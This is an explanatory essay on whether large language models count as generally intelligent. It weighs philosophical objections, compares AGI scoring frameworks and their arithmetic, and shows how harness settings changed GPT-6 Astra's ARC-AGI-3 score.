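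"Predicting the next token" describes a model's task but gives little information about how the model does it. A program might predict the last line of a correct proof by recalling the proof or by working it out, and the phrase covers both. Leon Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's standard would also be odd if applied to people. A complete account of the brain would presumably explain everything we do in terms of neurons, and nobody would take that as proof that we had never been intelligent. Vannacci can answer that our concept of intelligence comes from the human case, so humans qualify automatically, but this exempts humans from the test without showing that the test is a good one.

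In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion on the philosopher Brian Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, contributors disagreed about what is known of how language models work. One maintained that the models only interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen. Another, who has co-written reviews of research on models' inner workings, replied that interpolation is hard even to define for this kind of data. That contributor pointed to studies that found interpretable algorithms inside models, and to newer training methods that reward models for solving problems correctly as well as for producing plausible text.

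Feser would not accept any such finding. Stage magicians use ordinary means, so we know their tricks are illusions, however astonishing they become. Feser thinks the same is true of computers, because they respond only to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, and refinements only improve the simulation. John Searle's earlier argument also implied that no amount of behavioural success is enough. The comparison with magic is weaker for some tasks, because a program that appears to repair a script may really have repaired it, whereas a conjurer who appears to saw someone in half has not done so. Salvaggio (2026) concedes this about code in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. For consolation or legal judgement, Salvaggio argues that engineers have built systems to produce the signs by which we recognise thought, so using those signs as the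 test is circular. This is the same point as Maudlin's imitation fruit, and it is strongest where a reader's impression is the only check.

*Six misconceptions about large language models*, a July 2026 paper, argues that both sides make errors. People who announce AGI treat competence at tasks as evidence of agency or human-like understanding, while those who deny all understanding take next-token prediction as proof that nothing more is going on. The paper says current models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas but lack a body, a stable internal state and the ability to learn continuously.

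### Agency, bodies and learning

The two sides mostly agree about which features language models lacked in February 2026, but they disagree about whether general intelligence requires them.

Chen and colleagues concede that models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user sets a task. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they say gave accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner objected on Daily Nous that this barely engages with the serious view that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them flexibly. A contributor to Leiter Reports supported that view by arguing that nobody has specified the task in a truly open-ended situation, so a system that cannot decide what is worth doing relies on somebody else's intelligence to direct it.

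Another contributor replied that reasoning models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end, and that companies discourage independent goals because such goals would be dangerous. This is only a partial answer, because the subgoals still serve a goal that someone else chose. But an employee who gets every assignment from a manager can still show great intelligence in carrying it out. Whether a machine must also choose its assignments depends on the definition, and the one in *Nature* refers only to tasks.

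Chen and colleagues argue that demanding a body from AI reflects an anthropocentric bias. They point out that we would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. Conner answered that the serious version of the objection is that general intelligence requires feedback from an environment and the ability to adapt to it, rather than a human body, and that Hawking had both. This version of the objection weakens as harnesses give models more to act on. The shop owner's coding agent was already adapting to feedback when it responded to error messages, though in a very small environment.

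Leiter gave an example of what learning only from text can miss. Legal scholars have found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes decide for reasons of policy or politics that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that learns from the opinions is never exposed to those reasons. One reader asked whether this showed a lack of intelligence or only a lack of information. For a person, we would probably say a lack of information, since a bright law student can become a judge.

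Daniel Story noticed an inconsistency in the reply about bodies. Chen and colleagues call it anthropocentric to demand tasks that involve movement or the physical world, but their own definition of general intelligence is also anthropocentric, because it is based on the tasks humans can do. Story grants that an alien communicating by radio might be intelligent, but without abilities such as motor control it would not have general intelligence as the article defines it.

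Story's charge is correct, and the octopus example, which Chen and colleagues also use, does not answer it. Humans cannot control eight arms independently as an octopus can, so general intelligence does not require every ability found in nature, but it doesn't follow that a machine can lack abilities humans have and still qualify. Chen and colleagues could repair the argument by limiting the definition to tasks that need no body, or by counting physical tasks among the few exceptions that "almost all" permits. Either repair is reasonable but would make the conclusion more modest than a headline about "human-level intelligence" suggests.

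The reply about learning has a similar weakness. The objection is that children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but learning an unfamiliar subject is itself a cognitive task that humans can do, so slow learning counts as a gap in a test of general ability. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) still lists learning from limited data among the open problems. Elisa Freschi went further on Daily Nous, taking the disparity as a sign that babies recognise patterns while models merely accumulate data. The disparity alone does not show this, and evidence that models can pick up a new pattern from examples within a single prompt counts against it. What they learn this way normally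 disappears with the prompt, unless the harness saves it.

### The abilities themselves

Quattrociocchi and colleagues dispute the facts as well as the inference. Like Ng, they complain that developers tune models to benchmarks, and they add that performance then falls when conditions change slightly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also describes how small changes to a task can disrupt models' behaviour, and a gap between what models say and what they do as agents. Quattrociocchi and colleagues add an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This estimate is weak evidence about ability, because productivity also depends on how fast firms adopt a technology, and Chen and colleagues do not count profitability as part of intelligence.

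Stronger evidence comes from a study in which researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The ratings often agreed. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, however, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld a verdict, while the models tended to give a confident one even if the material included warnings of uncertainty. Chen and colleagues excuse models' false statements because humans also have false memories and assert them confidently. But as a reader of Daily Nous remarked, a philosophy professor can usually say which of their own answers are shaky. The study suggests that the models it tested were less able to do this, though better models could close the gap.

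The most dated part of the reply concerns mathematics. Language models had by then solved several problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues attributed this to rapid searching and recombining of known techniques. They had good grounds at the time. According to a paper quoted on Leiter Reports, the right expert could easily have solved any of the questions it covered, and several solutions announced as new had turned out to be in the literature already.

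Much stronger results came in the autumn of 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, having found it with the company's model Claude. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the proof filled 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

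These proofs considerably strengthen the factual side of the *Nature* argument. Mathematicians had sought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, so no model could have copied one from its training data. Under Maudlin's objection, this is the kind of behaviour to look for. It also puts AI in the superhuman tier for mathematics, which is more than Chen and colleagues thought their conclusion needed, and counts against the claim that models cannot sustain long chains of reasoning. The proof is weaker evidence that a model can direct its own research, because Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way. Feser's position is unaffected, since on his view a correct proof by a machine would be another simulation of reasoning.

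Breadth remains harder to show. In mathematics a computer can check the answer, so a model can be trained by trial and error, but no such check exists for judging whether a news source is reliable. Evidence of breadth also has to come from a single system. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, and an enhanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but these results don't show that either model could do both.

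## Scoring a model against the range of human abilities

Several groups have proposed measuring a system's breadth by giving it many different tests and comparing each result with human performance. The results usually form a jagged profile, the uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses typical of AI systems. To judge from this profile whether the system is AGI, researchers must also decide which people to compare it with, how much each ability counts, and whether strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Because these choices affect the verdict, people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the system is AGI.

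### Levels of AGI

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Levels of AGI, a framework that grades a system separately on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do). IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very high on performance and very low on generality.

The performance levels are based on percentiles of skilled people. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile, an "expert" one matches the 90th, and a system at the top level outperforms everyone. To count as competent AGI, a system has to reach the 50th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as evaluating its own work.

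Two scales describe an uneven system better than a yes or no, but people can still disagree about the result. According to Todd, the framework's 2025 update still placed current models at "emerging AGI", below the competent level. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises the original verdict differently, as "Competent" narrow AI and not AGI at any level. Both descriptions could fit a model that matches skilled people at a few tasks but does much worse over the full range. The remaining disagreement is about whether the lowest level should be called AGI.

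Todd defends the comparison with skilled people by arguing that employers hire specialists, so beating people picked at random is not very interesting. But the group of skilled people changes with the task. An accountant counts as skilled at tax returns but probably not at translation. A system at the median of every group would therefore be more versatile than any individual human. The framework also does not specify how many tasks make a "wide range", so two careful graders could disagree about the same system.

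### Ten domains and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) fixed the list of abilities in advance. It defines an AGI as an AI with mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities. Psychologists built it from more than a century of test results, using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which people's scores rise and fall together. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, at the bottom.

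*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten domains omit six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, that appear in one standard version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left these out because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. Still, a fixed list prevents people from declaring a system generally intelligent by picking the abilities at which it excels, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes.

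Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100% counts as AGI. Within a domain, smaller tests are worth one to four points each, usually with a pass mark. For example, a system earns two points for arithmetic if it scores more than 95% on a set of school word problems and has not memorised them. The results for GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) were as follows.

| Domain | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (out of 10) | GPT-5 (out of 10) |
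|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, recalling a set of images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retelling a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
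| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses of a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Rotating a shape mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The first version of the paper gave GPT-5 58%. With each domain as a percentage of full marks, the plain average of the revised scores is

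$$\frac{90+100+100+70+40+0+40+40+60+30}{10}=57$$

A third of the 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Mathematics and reasoning together contributed another 13 points.

The pass marks make some scores coarser than they look. A system gets all four points for avoiding invented facts if its error rate on a set of obscure questions is below 5%, and otherwise gets none. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 invented answers to more than 30% of these questions. If OpenAI had cut this to 6%, users would have noticed a great improvement, but the score would have stayed the same.

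The score for each ability is also capped. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a model that proves the Riemann hypothesis cannot score any higher there. The cap suits a test of breadth, because superhuman mathematics earns no extra points that could offset a lack of memory.

Full marks require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests, including competition-level algebra, undergraduate probability, and a place in the top tenth of people on a reasoning test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered all the tested areas, not just someone with a degree. Many graduates would score lower, so a system below 100% might still have broader abilities than most people. To find out, researchers would need to give all the tests to a large sample of people. Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards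 AGI, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with humans.

### How the total depends on the arithmetic

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points for the two combined, but Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions could be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts performance on other tests, but this may not be true of AI systems.

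Moderate changes to the weights have a modest effect on the average. Leaving out speed raises GPT-5's average to 60%. Giving memory storage 20% of the weight and dividing the rest equally among the other nine domains lowers it to 51%.

The total changes much more if strength in one domain cannot make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, just as the weakest part of a machine can limit the whole. Fourati therefore replaces the plain average with a generalised mean. For scores $s_1$ to $s_n$, it is

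$$\mathrm{AGI}_p=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power $p$ sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At $p=1$ the formula gives the plain average. As $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the $n$th root of the product of the scores. At $p=-1$ it gives the harmonic mean, which lets strengths compensate even less.

Suppose one system scores 60 in each of four domains, and another scores 80 in three domains and 0 in the fourth. Both have a plain average of 60. The balanced system scores 60 at every value of $p$, while the uneven one falls to 45 at $p=0.5$ and to about 25 at $p=0.25$. The uneven system's geometric mean is 0 because one of its scores is 0.

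Fourati does not choose a single value of $p$ but averages the results over the range from −1 to 1:

$$\mathrm{AGI}_{\mathrm{AUC}}=\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{AGI}_p\,dp$$

"AUC" stands for "area under the curve". The formula doesn't work with scores of zero, so Fourati replaces them with one millionth of full marks. The published calculation uses the first version of GPT-5's scores, but the revised scores give almost the same results.

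| Value of $p$ | First version | Revised scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 58% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 49% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 16% | 15% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Average over the whole range | 24% | 23% |

The zero for memory storage causes most of the drop. With the revised scores, $\mathrm{AGI}_p$ averages about 45% over the upper half of the range (0 to 1). Over the lower half it averages about 1%, because a single domain score near zero pulls the result almost to zero. The average of the two halves is 23%.

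This makes the result very sensitive to the floor. If the floor were 1% of full marks instead of a millionth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its overall score 36%, with no change in its abilities. Nobody can measure memory finely enough to tell those two floors apart. The 24% score is therefore a poor measure of distance from AGI, even if Fourati is right about weak links.

Fourati's second example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, has no zero scores. On 17 benchmarks from late 2025, its plain average is 72% and its score under the stricter measure is 67%. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything between sessions, so much of the apparent gap between Gemini 3 Pro's 67% and GPT-5's 24% comes from the choice of tests. Fourati warns that such percentages cannot measure progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

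No formula can settle whether a severe memory impairment rules out general intelligence. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could form almost no new lasting memories. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, but he needed care for the rest of his life. People who think of intelligence as reasoning would probably call him generally intelligent, while those who think of it as coping with the world have some reason to hesitate.

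The choice of mean does not affect whether a system reaches the official threshold of 100%, because every version of the formula gives 100% only when the system has full marks in every domain. It does matter for lower thresholds, such as the 95% that Khoja and Hiscott use in a forecast. Nine domains at 100% and one at 50% give a plain average of 95%, which passes, but a geometric mean of 93%, which fails. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja later wrote that newer models had increased confidence in this forecast.

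Khoja and Hiscott's article describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI, which is true of its score but does not mean that half the work remains. They expect ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but think that memory storage, worth only ten points, needs a breakthrough. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile of scores along with the total.

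### Above the median in all ten

Burnell and colleagues (2026), also at Google DeepMind, propose scoring a system on ten faculties separately, without combining the scores into a total. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of these. For each faculty, testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a large sample of people, then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

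The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly equivalent to a US high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues propose this because they want to include a wide range of people but also test knowledge and skills that usually develop through schooling. This standard is easier to meet than a comparison with specialists, as in the 2023 framework, or the all-round mastery that Hendrycks and colleagues require.

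The paper discusses three possible profiles, illustrated with hypothetical systems. A system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses". One above the median in all ten should do well in many real situations. One at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though the researchers would want further scrutiny before drawing any conclusion from this.

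Being above the median in all ten may sound like being slightly better than average, but few people would manage it. Half the sample is above the median in any one faculty. If the ten faculties were independent, the share above it in all ten would be

$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{1}{1024}$$

The true share is higher because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others, the pattern behind the g factor. If the abilities were perfectly correlated, half of all people would pass.

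For a simple case between these extremes, suppose that each of a person's ten scores is the sum of two parts, one common to all ten and one specific to that ability. If all eleven parts are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between any two abilities is 0.5. The person is above the median in all ten if the common part, with its sign reversed, is lower than every specific part. Because the curve is symmetric, the reversed common part is as likely as any specific part to be the lowest of the eleven numbers, so the chance of being above the median in all ten is one in eleven. The correlations between DeepMind's faculties may be higher or lower than 0.5, but on this assumption ten people in eleven would have at least one "significant cognitive weakness".

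A machine that fails this test may therefore still be at least as general as most humans, and one that passes is more evenly able than most of them. The test does exclude any machine that lacks a faculty, however strong it is elsewhere, and it needs neither weights nor an arbitrary floor. The 99th-percentile profile is far more demanding, since only one person in $10^{20}$ would have it if the faculties were independent.

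Requiring ten passes also gives measurement errors ten chances to cause a failure. If a system should pass every test, but each test had a 10% chance of wrongly putting it below the median, it would fail at least one 65% of the time, assuming the errors were independent. Burnell and colleagues recommend reporting the uncertainty of each estimate, partly because the same model can give very different results when it repeats a task.

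In March 2026 researchers still lacked many of the necessary tests, especially for five of the ten faculties: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, with $200,000 in prizes for new tests in these five areas. Entries closed on 16 April, and the organisers planned to announce the winners on 1 June. The contest was for tests rather than models, so its results could fill gaps in the framework but could not by themselves show how close any system is to AGI.

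### Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

Psychologists can compare two groups fairly only if people with the same ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to, a condition called measurement invariance. It can fail even between groups of people, for instance when a mathematics test uses difficult English and some test-takers are still learning the language. It can fail in many more ways between people and language models.

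In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a common test of reasoning, test-takers choose the missing pattern in a grid. Most people see the patterns easily, so their mistakes mainly come from failing to find the rule. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models, given the puzzles as images, did worse than most people. Given text descriptions of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and outperformed most people, so the image version was largely a test of their vision.

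Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by giving two points for the verbal version and two for the visual one. But a system with poor vision still loses points in several places. A blind mathematician would lose all ten points for visual processing, four for visual working memory and two for the visual puzzles, a total of 16 before counting any other task that uses pictures. Nobody would conclude that the mathematician was 16% short of general intelligence. The deduction makes sense if the score is meant to show whether a system has every common human ability, but less sense if it is meant to show how intelligent the system is.

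Tests of spelling raise a similar problem. One item is to count the letter "r" in "raspberry". A child who gets this wrong probably cannot spell the word. A language model receives tokens instead of single letters, so it may spell "raspberry" correctly in an essay but miscount its letters. The error matters to anyone who needs letters counted, but it is much weaker evidence of poor literacy than it would be in a child.

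A model's success on a test can also mislead. Repeating a list of digits backwards is a useful measure of working memory in people because they find it hard to hold many digits in mind. A model can refer back to the entire list in its input, so its success is weak evidence that it can keep track of a complicated situation. Burnell and colleagues therefore want several tasks of different kinds for each faculty, since an odd feature of one task can raise or lower the score.

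Human tests remain useful for showing which tasks a machine can do. If a model cannot retell a story after two days, that is a limitation whatever the cause. The tests are less reliable for explaining a failure or predicting performance on other tasks. Those inferences depend on how abilities correlate in people, and researchers would have to show separately that they correlate the same way in machines.

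### Search and long context in place of memory

GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage depends on strict rules. Testers must present the information in one session and ask about it in another, with external tools switched off. In one task, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about the plot after "48 hours' worth of experiences". In others, it has to remember a user's preference for the Oxford comma or apply a cipher someone taught it earlier in the week.

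In everyday use, a model can seem to have a much better memory than this. Its context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, may hold an entire book or a large computer program, so the model can refer to something from many pages earlier as long as the conversation continues. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", because a strong working memory compensates for missing long-term storage. Relying on the context window this way takes a lot of computing power, can overload the model's attention, and in their view fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

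Search can fill a different gap, since a model that looks facts up may stop inventing them without getting any better at recognising which facts it has learned. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore ban search in the test for invented facts. They allow it for questions about current affairs, such as who is president, because a fixed model has no information about events after its training.

People also rely on notes and reference books, and few would say that a doctor who checks a dose lacks medical knowledge. Whether a substitute counts depends on the claim. Notes saved by other software are no evidence that a model has a human-like memory, but they may be enough to show that a system can look after a client for a month. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, so the same product could score zero for memory with one group and get a good score from the other.

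A tester can check how well written notes substitute for memory. Suppose the shop owner's coding agent saves a note that the weekly total must exclude refunds. The next day it reads the note and gets the total right, so the note works as well as a memory for that fact. A better test would be whether the agent, after a month of repairs, handles a new kind of fault faster than it did at the start. Notes can carry over some of that experience, but only if the agent recorded the right lessons and finds them again when it needs them.

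### An old score for one product setting

Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in ChatGPT's "Auto" mode. In this mode, software called a router sends each message to either a fast model or a slower one that reasons at length before it replies. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore reflects a combination of models and the router's choices between them, rather than a single model under fixed conditions.

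Those choices could raise scores in some domains and lower them in others. A tester who always selected the slower model might have found better reasoning and worse speed. Khoja and Hiscott observed that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned at length about simple tasks, which made it needlessly slow. OpenAI could also change the router without changing either model, and a tester who repeated the battery a month later might then get a different total. Auto mode is a sensible choice for estimating what an ordinary user gets, but finding the most that GPT-5 can do would require trying each setting on each task.

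A model's score can also depend on its instructions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the definition does not specify whether showing an ability only when prompted is enough. The memory tests require a system to follow a user's preferences without a reminder, but most of the other tests present the task directly. A model might pass the planning test when asked for a plan, yet start a long job without making one.

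GPT-5's score is also out of date. In August 2026 the project's website still showed results for only GPT-4 and GPT-5. On the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-5 scored 150.0, compared with 147.5 for the leading model two months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. Much stronger models therefore existed by then, but the rise cannot be converted into a percentage of AGI because the index does not use the same ten domains.

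Early in 2026, Todd expected GPT-5.4 in an agent harness to beat GPT-5's score, particularly on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain. Todd thought current models were still worse than almost everyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, or at running a vending machine while someone tried to scam them. Some people answer that the models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like missing skills, and that if nobody has built the necessary software, AGI has not yet arrived.

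## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, when it played through a minimal harness. It scored 99.9% through a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. Knowing what the test is for helps in deciding which figure is better evidence about Astra.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

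François Chollet, who designed the test, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can make a system as good as they like at one game. Its results at that game are weak evidence of how it would cope with another. He therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. If two people start Portuguese without knowing a related language and reach the same standard, one after 20 lessons and the other after 200, the first is the more efficient learner.

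Chollet and Mike Knoop founded ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the tests, in 2024. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This is a demanding standard, but a system could in principle meet it before it had learned any useful job.

The first two versions of the test used the coloured grids described earlier. In the first public contest, in 2020, the best entry solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models later did much better, but the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the new test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), argues that some of the improvement came from practice. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, little in the private test is unfamiliar. When ARC Prize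 tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as in the colour code of ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

### The games

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn the player presses one of at most five keys, undoes a move or selects a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, the player has to find out by experiment how to move, what the guards do and what counts as winning.

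The designers allowed only knowledge they expected every player to have, such as the fact that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numerals and conventions like green for "go". The first level of each game is easy and works as a tutorial. Later levels combine the rules learned so far, and the designers checked that random key presses would almost never solve them. The test therefore measures how well a player can explore, learn how the game works, identify a goal and plan a route to it.

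ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games in three groups. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which means sending the games to the companies' servers, and it keeps another 55 for its own competition.

ARC Prize describes every game as solvable by humans. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed every level on the first attempt. Some untrained people can therefore solve each game, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. In one game, vc33, six of ten players completed all seven levels and one completed none, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

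### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number a person needs. For level $\ell$, let $h_\ell$ be the human baseline and $a_\ell$ the system's count. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, a completed level earns

$$S_\ell=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_\ell}{a_\ell}\right)^{2}\right)$$

and an unfinished level earns nothing. Because of the square, a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The cap limits the reward for a lucky shortcut. (The equation in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32.)

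Later levels count for more. In a game with $n$ levels, of which the system completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell},\ \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell\,S_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\ell}\right)$$

The first term prevents a system from making up for unfinished later levels by being very fast on early ones. The final score is the average over all games. A system that completes the first four of five levels at exactly the human baseline gets 10/15, or 67%, for that game. If it needs twice as many actions on each of the four, it gets 17%. A low total can therefore mean that a system got stuck early or that it solved many levels slowly.

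ARC Prize sets the baseline for a level at the median number of actions among the people who completed it. People who gave up are not counted, so matching the baseline means matching a typical successful player. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. ARC Prize previously used a stricter baseline, the second-best player's number of actions.

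Only actions in the game count towards the score, so a system can reason for an hour before pressing a key without lowering it. ARC Prize chose this measure because the number of actions shows how much experience of the game a player needed, which is close to Chollet's idea of efficiency. However, the formula doesn't account for experience gained before the test. A model that had trained on thousands of similar games would get the same score as one that had never seen anything like them if both took the same number of actions, so the test depends on the games being new.

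### July 2026: OpenAI changes two settings

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI found this low score puzzling because the model had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the score to what the harness did between moves.

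A language model retains information between requests only if other software stores it and sends it back. Models like Sol produce private reasoning before a visible reply. ARC Prize's harness sent back past moves and the short notes in the visible replies, but it discarded the private reasoning after every move. Sol's input on the next turn could show that it had pressed a key four times, but it included the theory Sol had been testing only if Sol had put that theory in its reply.

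The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A board has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold about 40 boards. In a long game, the model could lose the record of the early experiments that revealed the rules.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in ChatGPT and in its coding agent, Codex. The first, retained reasoning, sends the model's private reasoning back with each new request. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. Together they raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

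The right baseline for this comparison is 13.3%, Sol's official-harness score on the same public games. The better-known 7.8% comes from the semi-private set. It is unclear which set is harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's two scores, but ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores use standardised conditions, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had connected to Sol through an older API that lacked newer features. If so, the common harness may have put Sol at a disadvantage.

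### September 2026: Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two setups and published both results. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls these setups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter.

In the Standard harness, Astra receives the board, reasons, and replies with an action and any notes for later turns. The harness keeps the notes but drops the private reasoning, so on the next turn Astra has to reconstruct its plan from the notes. These were compact. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" records the position of the player's piece, that it is carrying nothing, and the direction it faces. Other entries list the next moves in order or the coordinates of each control.

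The Provider Adapter also compacts long conversations and preserves Astra's private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. Astra can therefore continue an earlier line of thought without writing itself a summary.

The table gives the score and total cost on the semi-private games. "Reasoning effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it replies.

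| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

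Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort at "none" than in the Standard harness at "max". The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness, but only about three points' difference in the adapter. ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so some of those small differences may be chance.

The bottom row is the hardest to explain. If "none" really turns private reasoning off, retaining that reasoning cannot account for the row's 61-point gap, and most of the gain must come from how the adapter handles the rest of the conversation. In the Standard harness, "none" also unexpectedly beat "low", possibly because Astra, without private reasoning, did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness kept. ARC Prize did not test the adapter's features separately, so this remains a guess.

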